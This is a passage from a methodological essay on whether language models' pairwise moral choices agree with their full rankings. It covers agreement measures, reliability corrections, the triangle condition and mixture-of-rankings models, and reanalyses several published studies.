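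Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, tested list length on a task with a known answer. They checked that GPT-4.1 knew the year of each event and then asked it to put the events in order. It got all 20 two-event lists right, but only 45% of five-event lists and 10% of ten-event lists. Tau was 0.88 for both of the longer lengths, which means the model ordered about 94% of pairs correctly. Longer lists offer more chances for a mistake. The results also don't establish that pairs were easier, because a model that is right about 94% of pairs has a 29% chance of getting all 20 two-event lists right. GPT-5 made no ordering errors at any length when set to medium or high reasoning.

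### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Putting a price on each option can produce a different ranking from choosing between them. Psychologists found this in people in the 1970s. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) describes the usual test, which counts how many people choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one, and compares this with the number who do the opposite.

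A 2026 experiment applied the idea to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of gambles, each with a likely small prize and an unlikely large one. In separate conversations, the models chose between the two gambles and gave a selling price for each. If c is the share of choices that favour the safer gamble and v is the chance that its price is higher, the rate of inconsistency is

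$$c(1 - v) + (1 - c)v$$

With the main wording, models' choices and prices disagreed in an average of 48.4% of cases at their lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at their highest. Most of these inconsistencies followed the human pattern of choosing the safer gamble but pricing the riskier one higher. This happened in 38.9% of cases at the lowest settings and 25.4% at the highest, while the reverse happened in 9.5% and 5.3%. Inconsistency was rare when one gamble was plainly better, so the models could compare gambles in general.

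Noise in the prices could still explain the imbalance between the two directions. If a model chose the safer gamble 80% of the time, but its prices favoured each gamble equally often, the rates would be 40% and 10%. Even then the methods would give different results, because the choices would show a clear preference and the prices none. The experiment involved money, so it doesn't settle whether moral ratings predict moral choices, but it is a good reason not to substitute a sorted list of ratings for a request for a ranking.

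### Getting a usable ranking

Shuffling the options matters most. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) notes that models can rank the same candidates differently when the input order changes, and that combining rankings from several orders improves stability but requires more model calls. For six options, six arrangements are enough to put each option in every position once.

Researchers also need to sample several lists to estimate how often the model puts one option above another. With six options, 30 lists give 30 observations of each of the 15 pairs, while 30 pairwise questions give only two, though observations from the same list aren't independent. Researchers can then apply the same aggregation rule to the lists and the pairwise choices, so that any difference between the results doesn't come from the rule.

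Shorter lists are easier to check, and models are less likely to leave an option out of them. *Likert or Not* (2025), which had models rank documents by relevance, retried invalid answers up to three times and then put any missing document last. That would be a bad rule for a moral ranking, because a model may leave out an option it objects to discussing, and its refusal would be recorded as a low priority. A strict answer format can also hide refusals. When GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer freely about which of two tasks they would rather do, they often declined to choose between two they disfavoured, but they had to pick one when the format required it.

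Reasoning before answering clearly helped with chronology, where there is a correct order. Its value for moral rankings is less obvious, and GPT-4o's lists became less accurate when it first wrote out the pairs. Reasoning also changes what the token probabilities mean. In pair questions from one benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that the average spread of GPT-4o's judgments, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.065 to 0.002 when it explained itself first. The explanation has mostly settled the answer, so the probabilities are a poor guide to what the model would choose after a different explanation. Sampling the whole response again, including the reasoning, captures that variation. Lists and pair questions should also use the same reasoning setting. Otherwise, a difference between the orderings could come from the amount of reasoning rather than the format.

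## Measuring how far the two orderings disagree

A researcher can ask a model to choose between pairs of options and to rank the same options, then use the same rule to turn each set of answers into an ordering. The two orderings will rarely match exactly. To interpret the mismatch, the researcher needs to know how large it is and how much of it would have appeared if the model had answered the same kind of question twice.

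### Three measures of agreement

Kendall's tau compares the orderings pair by pair. If they put C pairs in the same order and D pairs in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Six options form 15 pairs, so two orderings that differ by one swap of neighbours have a tau of (14 − 1)/15, or 0.87. Each further reversed pair lowers tau by 0.13. Agreement this close would rarely arise by chance, because only six of the 720 possible orders are within one such swap of a given order. But better-than-chance agreement shows only that the two methods have something in common.

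Tau also gives every pair the same weight. Swapping first and second place lowers it as much as swapping fifth and sixth, although only the first swap changes what a model does when it can act on just one option. Agreement on the top option, the share of scenarios in which both methods put the same option first, captures this difference. It ignores everything below first place, so it works best alongside tau.

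Neither measure accounts for how strong a preference is. Suppose a model picks care over fairness in 52% of pair questions but ranks care higher in 48% of its lists. Tau counts this four-point gap as a disagreement. If the model also picks care over loyalty in 95% of pair questions and ranks care higher in 55% of lists, tau counts that as agreement despite the 40-point gap.

The remedy is to compare the probabilities for each pair directly. Percentage points are the easiest unit to read. Odds are more useful for testing IIA, which is a condition on odds, and the natural measure of change is the logarithm of their ratio:

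$$d_{AB} = \ln \frac{\text{odds of A over B in pair questions}}{\text{odds of A over B in the other format}}$$

A value of zero means the format made no difference. When pair questions are compared with full rankings, $d$ is zero under any random utility model that governs both formats, but when they are compared with menu choices, only IIA guarantees that $d$ is zero. A change in odds between pair questions and menu choices is therefore weaker evidence of unstable preferences than the same change between pair questions and full rankings.

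### What each method's own noise allows

The chooser with strengths of 5, 3 and 2 had stable preferences, but the average tau between two of its rankings was only 0.10. A researcher who compared one such ranking with one round of pair questions could therefore find a tau close to zero and wrongly conclude that the formats conflict. To interpret that tau, the researcher also needs to know how closely each method agrees with itself when repeated, using as many answers in each repeat as in the main comparison.

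For correlations there is a standard correction. If $r_{12}$ is the correlation between two methods, and $r_{11}$ and $r_{22}$ are the correlations of each method with its own repeats, the corrected value is

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{12}}{\sqrt{r_{11}\, r_{22}}}$$

Spearman's correlation compares the positions that two orderings give each option. In Sato's non-moral test with five features, it was 0.916 between repeats of the pairwise method and 0.707 between repeats of direct ranking. Under the formula, the two methods would correlate at only about 0.80 even if they measured the same order. The formula assumes that the two methods' errors are independent, and it doesn't apply exactly to tau, for which simulation is safer.

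Correcting for reliability sometimes makes little difference. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compared eight reasonably reliable methods of ranking 15 models by persuasiveness, again a non-moral question. The average correlation between methods was 0.25, and the correction raised it only to 0.29. Noise can't explain that much disagreement, so the methods must largely have measured different things.

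Agreement between repeated measurements is informative only if the repeats are independent. Pokharel and colleagues simulated judgments about 30 options and built orderings from random subsets of one set of answers. Agreement between two orderings rose from about 0.55 when each used a fifth of the pairs to 1.0 when each used all of them, because both then used identical data. Similarly, when a researcher sends a model the same prompt many times at temperature zero, the setting that minimizes randomness, the answers barely vary, so agreement is high even if the measurement is poor.

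Repeats should therefore vary details that shouldn't matter, starting with the order of the options. Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using six sets of violations and both presentation orders. Reversing the order changed the resulting ranking or the pattern of cycles in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set. In the most extreme case, xAI's Grok model ranked physical harm as the worst of seven kinds of violation in one order and as the second least bad in the other. The tau between those two rankings is −0.71, even though both came from pair questions with the same wording. If a researcher had compared a ranking given as a list with only one of these pairwise rankings, position bias could easily have outweighed any effect of the format.

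### Changing only the format

The pair questions and the ranking request also have to match in wording and permitted answers. Mahajan and colleagues found that the correlation between the abstract value priorities of Meta's Llama-3.1-405B and its choices in dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the abstract questions allowed "equal preference" and "depends" as answers. When the dilemmas allowed them too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because so few decisive answers remained. If pair questions force a choice while a ranking request permits ties, that difference could likewise change how much the two orderings appear to disagree.

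That study also used win rates to order the abstract values and Elo ratings to order the values in dilemmas. As in the earlier example with options A, B and C, changing the rule can change the order even when the answers stay the same, so both formats should use the same rule. It is also sensible to use several wordings and ask for both a pairwise choice and a full ranking in each. Chawla and colleagues gave their models every pair in four wordings and both orders, and the same templates could easily be used to ask for a ranking.

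The last control is to estimate the uncertainty in tau, usually by resampling whole scenarios. Answers about the same scenario tend to resemble one another, so a researcher who treats every answer as independent will be overconfident. From a study with 1,000 scenarios, a program draws 1,000 at random with replacement, keeps all the pair and list answers for each, rebuilds both orderings and recalculates tau. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval for tau. The program keeps the pair and list answers together because a scenario that strongly favours care will usually do so in both formats.

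### Care and fairness in 1,079 dilemmas

The best published data on how the number of options affects models' moral choices come from Jotautaitė and colleagues, whose security-flaw dilemma appeared earlier. They tested nine models on 1,079 dilemmas, offering one, two, three or six courses of action. They shuffled the options and chose the wording of each question at random from several versions. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude-3.5, all date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may be of little use for judging current systems, but they still make a good worked example.

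The paper gives pairwise results for four of the models. GPT-4o's average win rates are 72% for care, 59% for fairness, 54% for liberty, 48% for authority, 44% for sanctity and 24% for loyalty. There are no cycles, so Copeland's and Kemeny's rules give the same order, and dropping any one foundation does not change the order of the others.

Given all six options, GPT-4o chose fairness in 33% of dilemmas and care in 29%, followed by liberty (18%), authority (9%), sanctity (7%) and loyalty (4%). This order differs from the pairwise one only in that care and fairness swap places, which gives a tau of 13/15, or 0.87. But GPT-4o picked one option per dilemma rather than ranking all six, so this tau doesn't measure the agreement between a pairwise ordering and a full ranking.

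The table shows how care and fairness fared in the four models.

| Model | Care–fairness in pairs | Odds | Care–fairness among six | Odds | Tau, pairs against six-option shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56%–44% | 1.27 | 33%–27% | 1.22 | 0.93 (one tie) |
| GPT-4o | 60%–40% | 1.50 | 29%–33% | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Claude-3 | 53%–47% | 1.13 | 26%–36% | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Claude-3.5 | 51%–49% | 1.04 | 28%–37% | 0.76 | 0.73 |

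Three of the four models seem to change their first choice. A rough calculation shows how much of this to believe. Across 1,079 dilemmas, GPT-4o's percentages correspond to about 647 choices of care and 432 of fairness in pairs, and 313 and 356 on the six-option menu. The standard error of the change in log odds is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{647} + \frac{1}{432} + \frac{1}{313} + \frac{1}{356}} \approx 0.10$$

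The log odds of care over fairness fell by ln(1.50/0.88), or about 0.53. This is more than five standard errors, so the odds clearly fell, probably by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.1.

The swap at the top is much less certain. Fairness led care by four percentage points on the six-option menu, with a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −1 to 9 points. GPT-4o clearly preferred care to fairness in pairs, but the two were nearly tied on the six-option menu.

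Claude-3.5 shows the opposite pattern. Its 51–49 split in pairs is indistinguishable from a tie, but fairness led by nine points, nearly four standard errors, when it chose among all six options. Its odds also fell clearly, by a little over three standard errors. Both models therefore moved towards fairness when they had more options, but neither shows a clear reversal, which would require solid leads for care in pairs and for fairness among six. GPT-3.5's odds hardly changed.

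These standard errors treat the dilemmas as independent and ignore that both formats used the same ones. If a model that picks care from the pair also tends to pick it from the six, the true error on the change is smaller. But GPT-4o wrote all the dilemmas from one set of instructions, and any near-duplicates among them would make the true error larger. The fall in GPT-4o's odds would be statistically insignificant only if the 1,079 dilemmas carried no more information than about 140 independent ones.

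Jotautaitė and colleagues also presented each option alone and asked whether to take it. GPT-4o agreed to the care option in 91% of dilemmas, sanctity in 83%, liberty in 77%, authority in 76%, fairness in 68% and loyalty in 44%. The tau between this order and the pairwise ordering is only 0.33. Approving of an action is different from giving it priority, so the paper goes too far in treating such differences as inconsistency. A manager can think it sensible to stop other projects and rework the software, and still put telling the users first.

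### Stable preferences can look unstable after pooling

The fall in GPT-4o's odds violates IIA in the pooled figures, but the model may still satisfy IIA in every individual dilemma. Suppose two types of scenario are equally common, and the model follows fixed strengths in each.

| | Care | Fairness | Liberty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength in type 1 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Strength in type 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
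| Pooled share, care and fairness only | 50% | 50% | – |
| Pooled share, all three | 30% | 45% | 25% |

In pair questions, care is chosen over fairness 80% of the time in type 1 and 20% in type 2, so the pooled odds are 1. When liberty is added, it accounts for half the choices in type 1, leaving care with 40% and fairness with 10%, and for none in type 2. The odds of care over fairness stay at 4 to 1 in type 1 and 1 to 4 in type 2, as IIA requires, but the pooled odds fall to 30/45, or 0.67.

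Liberty took its share from the scenarios where care was strong, so care lost more. The same may have happened with GPT-4o. If the dilemmas in which it favours care over fairness also tend to have an attractive liberty or authority option, the pooled odds of care over fairness would fall on the six-option menu even if its preference between the two stayed the same in every dilemma. The published shares can't rule this out.

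Full rankings don't have this problem. If the model ranked the three options according to the same strengths, care would come above fairness in 80% of type 1 lists and 20% of type 2 lists, or 50% overall, as in the pair questions. When the two formats match within every scenario, they also match on average. This is a strong practical reason to ask for whole lists instead of first choices.

With menu choices, a researcher can instead test regularity, which requires that adding an option never raises care's share. Pooling scenarios can't create a violation if the mix of scenarios stays the same, because the average share can rise only if the share rises in at least one scenario. The test can miss real violations, though, because a rise in one type of scenario may be offset by a fall in another.

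The alternative, measuring the odds within each dilemma, requires repeating each question. The 2025 study ran its six-option question only once per dilemma. With 100 answers to the pair question and 100 to the full menu, and shares like GPT-4o's, the standard error of $d$ for one dilemma would be about 0.33. Averaging over 20 dilemmas would reduce it to about 0.07, easily small enough to detect a change of 0.53, but would take 4,000 questions for one pair of options. Dilemmas in which the model always picks the same option would have to be excluded, because their log odds are infinite.

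Pooling can also make pairwise choices look more consistent than they are. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had identical rankings, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad, but none of GPT-5.2's 12 separate sets of answers produced that ranking. Comparing that average with a full ranking for one scenario would measure differences between scenarios as well as between formats.

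### A strange result with three options

In all four models, no foundation's share rises when the menu grows from a pair to all six options, so that comparison passes the regularity test. The three-option menus fail it badly. GPT-4o chose loyalty over care in 13% of pair questions. Adding a third foundation should not have raised loyalty's share, but it rose to between 23% and 27%, depending on which foundation was added, an increase far too large to be sampling error.

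GPT-4o favoured care over loyalty by 6.7 to 1 in pairs and about 7 to 1 on the six-option menu, but by only 1.7–2.0 to 1 in triples. It would be very strange for a real menu effect to appear with three options and vanish with six. The effect would also have to occur with every third option and in all four models, since the other three models show the same pattern.

An artifact in the three-option data seems more likely. Suppose 60% of the recorded answers were spread evenly over the three options, and the other 40% followed the pairwise odds against care. GPT-4o's shares for care, fairness and loyalty would then be 42%, 35% and 23%, which match the reported figures exactly. The fit is looser for care, liberty and loyalty, where the same split would give 45%, 32% and 24% but the paper reports 46%, 26% and 27%. The evenly spread answers would give every option at least 20%, which would also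 explain why no option in any triple has a lower share for any of the four models. A script that sometimes matched shuffled options to the wrong foundations could produce this pattern, but so could other faults, and the raw answers would be needed to tell them apart.

Random answers can't explain the fall in the odds of care over fairness, because they move odds towards even but never past it. If some of GPT-4o's pair answers were random, its true preference for care in pairs was stronger than 60–40, and the change on the full menu was larger than it appears.

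Citing the triples as evidence that models break regularity would be unwise until someone checks the raw data. Decoy experiments are a better way to test for such violations.

### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

No published study appears to have asked the same models both to choose between pairs of competing moral options and to rank those same options. Neuman and colleagues asked models to rank the moral foundations directly. Care and fairness ranked highest, and purity, their name for sanctity, was commonly last. In the pairwise data from 2025, loyalty came last in all four models and sanctity was fifth. But Neuman and colleagues used newer models and abstract principles, while the pairwise study used older models and concrete dilemmas, so the difference could have many causes besides the format.

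In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the same 307 dilemmas in two-option and four-option versions. The models chose from the listed options, and the researchers took the majority choice across five wordings, which discards information about how often a model would choose each option. The two added options were a compromise and a reframing of the problem, so a model could have good reasons to prefer them to both original options.

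*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) comes closest to measuring this disagreement. It used both pairwise choices and full rankings, though mainly to check its materials. It started from 146 of the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues wrote. For each one, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions, giving a seven-step ladder that might run, for example, from a poor generator to an excellent one.

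GPT-5.5 then judged the ladders in both formats. It answered all 21 pair questions for each ladder in both orders, and 123 of the 146 ladders passed. It also ranked the seven versions of each outcome in a single list, and 109 lists matched the intended order exactly. The lower count doesn't mean that lists were less accurate, because a ladder could pass the pair test with two wrong answers out of 42, while a list failed if one item was misplaced. The overall tau for the lists was 0.973, which is equivalent to about 41 reversed pairs, or just over one for each of the 37 lists that failed. A typical failure was therefore a single swap of neighbours.

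Both formats therefore recovered nearly the same order, at least when one option was plainly better than the next. The paper's counts of ladders that passed both tests contradict its totals, so we can't use them to tell whether the formats failed on the same ladders. We can also infer little from this agreement about close moral conflicts, because the seven versions differ in degree along one dimension and don't represent competing values.

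Ajayi and colleagues kept the 100 ladders that passed the pair test, the ranking test and a check that each step changed only the intended property. In the main experiment, 16 model configurations compared every step with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers step 5 to step 4, step 5 should win at least as often as step 4 against the same unrelated statement. The researchers counted how often the win rate rose or held steady through all seven steps.

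When models compared two steps of a ladder directly, they agreed with the intended order 97.3% of the time on average. When they instead compared each step with outside statements, the steps' win rates rose or held steady along the whole ladder in only 59.5% of cases. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning had the widest gap, scoring 95.8% on direct comparisons and 25.3% on indirect ones. Reasoning raised its indirect score to 58.2% and also helped the two larger versions of GPT-5.4, but it lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%.

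The indirect test is harsh in one way, since a single dip anywhere in seven steps counts as a failure. If two neighbouring steps had true win rates of 50% and 60%, 20 independent answers for each would show a dip by chance about a fifth of the time. The general direction was usually right, and on average 77% of comparisons showed a statistically detectable upward trend.

The test is also lenient in one respect, because a flat line passes. If a model always prefers an outside statement to all seven steps, it counts as consistent without having distinguished between the steps. This may explain why Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, at 80.1% with reasoning, but also the lowest share of comparisons with a statistically detectable upward trend, at 58.0%. The ranking of models on this test therefore deserves less weight than the gap between direct and indirect comparisons, which appears in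 every model with both scores.

That gap is a disagreement within the pairwise method, between a model's choice when it sees two options together and the choice implied by its comparisons of each with a third. A researcher could find a near-perfect tau between lists and direct pair questions and still be unable to predict how either option would fare against a new one. Most of the 100 ladders cover subjects such as US politics (29) and personal finances (15). Only 11 cover human well-being and three cover personal freedom, so the size of the gap for moral conflicts remains an open question.

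## Whether any mix of rankings can reproduce the pairwise choices

If one random utility model describes a language model's answers in both formats, the language model chooses A over B in pairwise questions exactly as often as it ranks A above B in full rankings. Sometimes no mix of rankings could reproduce how often it chooses each option in each pair. Its full rankings must then disagree with its pairwise choices, and the pairwise data alone are enough to prove this.

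### The triangle condition

Suppose a model chooses A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% of the time, and A over C 50% of the time. In any mix of rankings that matches the first two figures, 20% of the rankings put B above A and 20% put C above B. At least 60% must therefore put A above B and B above C, which also puts A above C. But the model chose A over C only 50% of the time, so no mix of rankings can reproduce all three figures.

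The general rule, often called the triangle condition, is that any three options, taken in any order, must satisfy

$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) - P(A \succ C) \le 1$$

In the example the sum is 1.1. Bringing it down to 1 requires changing the three shares by at least 10 percentage points in total, so the share for at least one pair must differ by 3.3 points or more between the pairwise choices and the full rankings. Some disagreement is therefore certain, though it could be too small to matter.

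| A over B | B over C | A over C | Sum | Majorities | Can rankings match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 1.1 | A, B, C (A and C tie) | No |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | 1.2 | A, B, C | No |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | 1.0 | Cycle | Yes |
| 70% | 90% | 40% | 1.2 | Cycle | No |

Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives the 90–90–60 example and suggests that it could arise if the chooser has one fixed order but finds A and C much harder to compare than the other pairs. A language model could also produce the 80–80–50 pattern if position bias alone decided its choices between A and C. Position bias is therefore worth checking for before treating a violation as a fact about the model's moral preferences.

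The 67–67–33 example goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. It comes from an equal mix of three rotated rankings like those described earlier (ABC, BCA and CAB). The majorities form a cycle, but the mix reproduces the shares perfectly. Some stronger cycles cannot be reproduced by any mix of rankings, including the one in the last row, which has the same invented win rates as the earlier table for care, fairness and loyalty.

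A majority order and a mix of rankings therefore represent different explanations of why answers vary. In a commentary on another team's paper, *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) describe the first as a fixed preference with noisy responses and the second as a shifting preference with error-free responses. A set of choices can fit either explanation, both or neither.

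The triangle condition always holds when all the choices are close enough to even. If no option is chosen more than two-thirds of the time in any pair, the sum can't exceed 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, encountered this when they tested 20 open models on choices between gambles, a non-moral task. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 increased the average number of sets that passed from 25.2 to 28.1 out of 30. They attribute the increase to the higher temperature pushing every probability towards 50%, not to more coherent preferences.

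With up to five options, the triangle condition is a complete test, as *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* notes. With six or more, every set of three can pass even though no mix of rankings reproduces all the pair shares. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) mentions doubts that anyone will find a manageable set of conditions that works for any number of options. For six or seven options, though, a computer can list all 720 or 5,040 rankings and search for weights that reproduce every pair share.

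If the pairwise choices pass this test, at least one mix of rankings fits them, but the test doesn't identify which one. *Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations* (Aledo, Domínguez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four options. A beats each of the others 90% of the time, B and C each beat D 90% of the time, and B and C split evenly. The paper's mix is 50% ABCD, 40% ACBD and 10% DCBA. A mix of 30% ABCD, 40% ACBD and 10% each of BACD, CABD and DABC would give the same pairwise shares. A comes last in 10% of the rankings in the paper's mix but never falls below second place in the alternative. Asking for full rankings would reveal this difference, which pairwise questions can't detect.

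### Sixty sets of moral violations

Wasson and colleagues applied both tests to their comparisons of moral violations. They used seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory, with care split into physical and emotional harm, and a one-sentence vignette for each. In one set of vignettes, a morgue employee eating pizza off a dead body represents a sanctity violation, and a coach's wife sponsoring a bake sale for her husband's rival team represents disloyalty. The seven principles make 21 pairs, and each model compared them at six levels of severity and in two presentation orders, which produced 12 sets of pairwise choices per model.

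The researchers asked each model to answer "1" or "2" and used the probability of each number as the first token instead of sampling answers. This gives a choice share without sampling error, but it excludes models whose token probabilities aren't available, such as Claude. It also required turning reasoning off, so the results may not hold for models that reason before answering.

| Model | Sets with a majority order (of 12) | Sets that fit a mix of rankings (of 12) |
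|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 0 |
| Total (of 60) | 36 | 13 |

All 13 sets that fit a mix of rankings also had a majority order, so Condorcet's pattern never appeared. Another 23 sets had a majority order, but no mix of rankings could reproduce their pairwise choices exactly. The remaining 24 had no majority order and fit no mix of rankings.

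The total of 13 failures out of 60 doesn't distinguish large failures from trivial ones. In eight sets, the model followed one order with at least 90% probability in every pair, but at least three of the eight still failed the mixture test. The triangle sum in such a set can't exceed 1 + 1 − 0.9 = 1.1, and a model that wrote the same order every time would match every pair share to within 10 percentage points, which is good agreement for most purposes.

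The pass rate is also hard to compare with the much higher one for gambles. A single violation in any set of three is enough to fail, and the seven principles form 35 such sets, while the five options Song and colleagues used form ten. They also averaged the two presentation orders before testing, which moves position-biased answers towards 50%.

Comparing the language models with people has a similar problem. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, the human study on which Wasson and colleagues based their design, found that all 28 participants' choices were consistent with both a single noisy order and a mix of orders. But researchers can only estimate a person's choice probabilities from repeated answers, so a test on people has to allow for sampling error, while the test on the language models allowed almost no deviation.

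### What averaging did to the 12 sets

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both tests. All four ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. Gemini's average fitted a mix of rankings, although none of its 12 sets did.

This can happen because averaging opposing answers brings the shares closer to 50%, where the triangle condition is easy to satisfy. If every set fits a mix of rankings, their average always will too. But averaging sets that each have a clear majority order can produce a cycle. Suppose the shares for A over B, B over C and A over C are 90%, 60% and 90% in one set and 20%, 90% and 0% in another. The majority order is A, B, C in the first set and B, C, A in the second, but the averages of 55%, 75% and 45% form a cycle.

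For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged order matched none of the model's individual sets. The paper's text wrongly lists GPT-5.2 instead of Gemini, but its results show GPT-5.2's averaged order in both sets from the fourth severity level. DeepSeek and Grok each had a set that differed from the model's averaged order only by swapping two adjacent items. The averaged order describes some sets reasonably well and others very poorly.

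Some of the variation between sets may come from a recording error. In one case each for Gemini, Grok and Llama 4, swapping the positions of the two violations reversed 20 of the 21 pairs, so the second ranking is the first turned upside down, except for one swap of neighbours. A script that credited the wrong option after the swap would explain this more simply than position bias, which would have to override the content of nearly every pair. The rankings would then follow the arbitrary layout of the prompts, but all three original rankings look like ordinary moral rankings, with disloyalty as the least bad violation. The researchers have published the raw probabilities, so someone could check.

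Such an error wouldn't change the 36 or the 13, because reversing every choice in a set doesn't affect whether an order or a mix of rankings fits it. But it would weaken the finding that presentation order changed the results in 26 of 30 cases. It would also have pulled the affected models' averages towards 50%, making them more likely to pass the mixture test.

### Several orderings in one model

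Chawla and colleagues start from the idea that a model's contradictory choices come from several orderings, each consistent on its own. They tested seven open-weight models on 50 characters from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a driverless car should spare. The characters differ in traits such as age, profession and whether they are crossing legally. GPT-OSS 20B's choices formed a cycle. It would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

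Their model is a mixture of Bradley–Terry orderings. For each answer, it selects ordering k with probability $\pi_k$. It then flips a fair coin with probability $\alpha_k$, and otherwise follows that ordering's strengths. The chance of choosing i over j is

$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_k \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\frac{s_{ik}}{s_{ik}+s_{jk}}\right]$$

They allowed up to five orderings and calculated an effective number of orderings that accounts for how common each one is. Two equally common orderings count as 2, while a 90–10 split counts as about 1.4.

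| Source of the choices | Effective number of orderings |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 (the fit did not converge well) |
| Human participants | 2.57 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 |

DeepSeek's figure may be less reliable because it is almost at the limit of five, and in simulations the method recovered five orderings less accurately than it recovered fewer.

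To check that the extra orderings weren't just fitting noise, the researchers hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the mixture to the rest and predicted the hidden answers. They repeated this until they had hidden each pair once. Across the Moral Machine and three non-moral tasks, the mixture usually predicted at least as well as a single ordering. The gains were largest on the Moral Machine and on a task about which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The need for several orderings can therefore reflect confusion about facts as well as competing values.

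The prediction results are good evidence that one set of Bradley–Terry strengths is too simple, but weaker evidence for the particular orderings in the mixture. The mixture uses only the total wins in each pair, and different mixes of rankings can produce the same pair shares, as the example with options A to D shows. It also pools four wordings and both presentation orders, so an ordering could partly reflect how the model responds to one wording. Contradictions remained when the researchers held the wording and presentation order fixed, but they didn't refit the mixture under those conditions.

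### Strong stochastic transitivity is not a test of random utility

Chawla and colleagues base their case against a single ordering on strong stochastic transitivity. This condition requires that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A's win rate against C is at least the higher of those two win rates. The language models violated it by more than sampling noise could explain.

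The paper states that all random utility models satisfy this condition, but that is true only under its narrow definition, in which each option has a fixed score plus independent noise from the same distribution. The win rate then depends only on the gap between two scores. If A leads B and B leads C, A's lead over C is the sum of those two leads, so A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

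The condition can fail without that assumption about noise. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) uses a set of dice to show that the noise must be identically distributed as well as independent. One die has four 4s and two 0s, the second has only 3s, and the third has two 6s and four 2s. The first beats the second two-thirds of the time, the second beats the third two-thirds of the time, and the third beats the first 56% of the time. Rolling all three always ranks them, so this is a random utility model, and it satisfies the triangle condition.

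People's snack choices are a less contrived example. In data that Si reanalysed, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% and KitKat over fruit snacks 61%. These choices violate strong stochastic transitivity, which would require the last figure to be at least 84%, but a mix of four rankings reproduces all three exactly. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) notes that most random choice models don't satisfy the condition and that many experiments contradict it.

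The violations therefore rule out a single Bradley–Terry ordering, but not random utility models in general. They also don't rule out the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues used, because it lets the variance differ between outcomes. The mixture that Chawla and colleagues propose is a random utility model, so it satisfies the triangle condition and can't exactly reproduce choices that violate it.

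### Failing the exact test and still predicting better

Wasson and colleagues found that no mix of rankings fit 47 of the 60 sets. That result is consistent with the mixture model's success, because a mixture can fail an exact test and still be much more accurate than a single ordering. This is true for the model that chose A over B in 80% of pair questions, B over C in 80% and A over C in 50%.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
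|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Best single Bradley–Terry ordering | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| 53.3% ABC, 23.3% BCA, 23.3% CAB | 77% | 77% | 53% |

The mix of rankings misses each figure by about 3 points, and the single ordering misses each by about 20. A test that requires an exact match would reject both, but a comparison of predictive accuracy would strongly favour the mix.

The two studies also differ in almost everything else. Wasson and colleagues compared seven violations at a time, using first-token probabilities from models with reasoning turned off. Chawla and colleagues compared 50 characters, using sampled answers that sometimes followed reasoning. The studies had no models in common. Neither study reports the distance between the choices and the nearest mix of rankings. This distance would be more useful than a pass or fail result because it is the smallest possible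 gap between a model's pairwise choices and its full rankings. The computer search over 5,040 orders could easily be adapted to calculate it for the 60 published sets.

If a model draws on several orderings, a single full ranking is a poor moral profile because it may show only one of them. In the human Moral Machine data, for example, the most common ordering, with 59% of the weight, favors children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, favors doctors and executives over them. A single ranking could miss either one. A researcher studying a model with a similar mix would need to ask for the ranking many times and report how often each kind of order appears. For a model like Gemma 4 31B, where one ordering was enough, averaging several lists would lose much less information.

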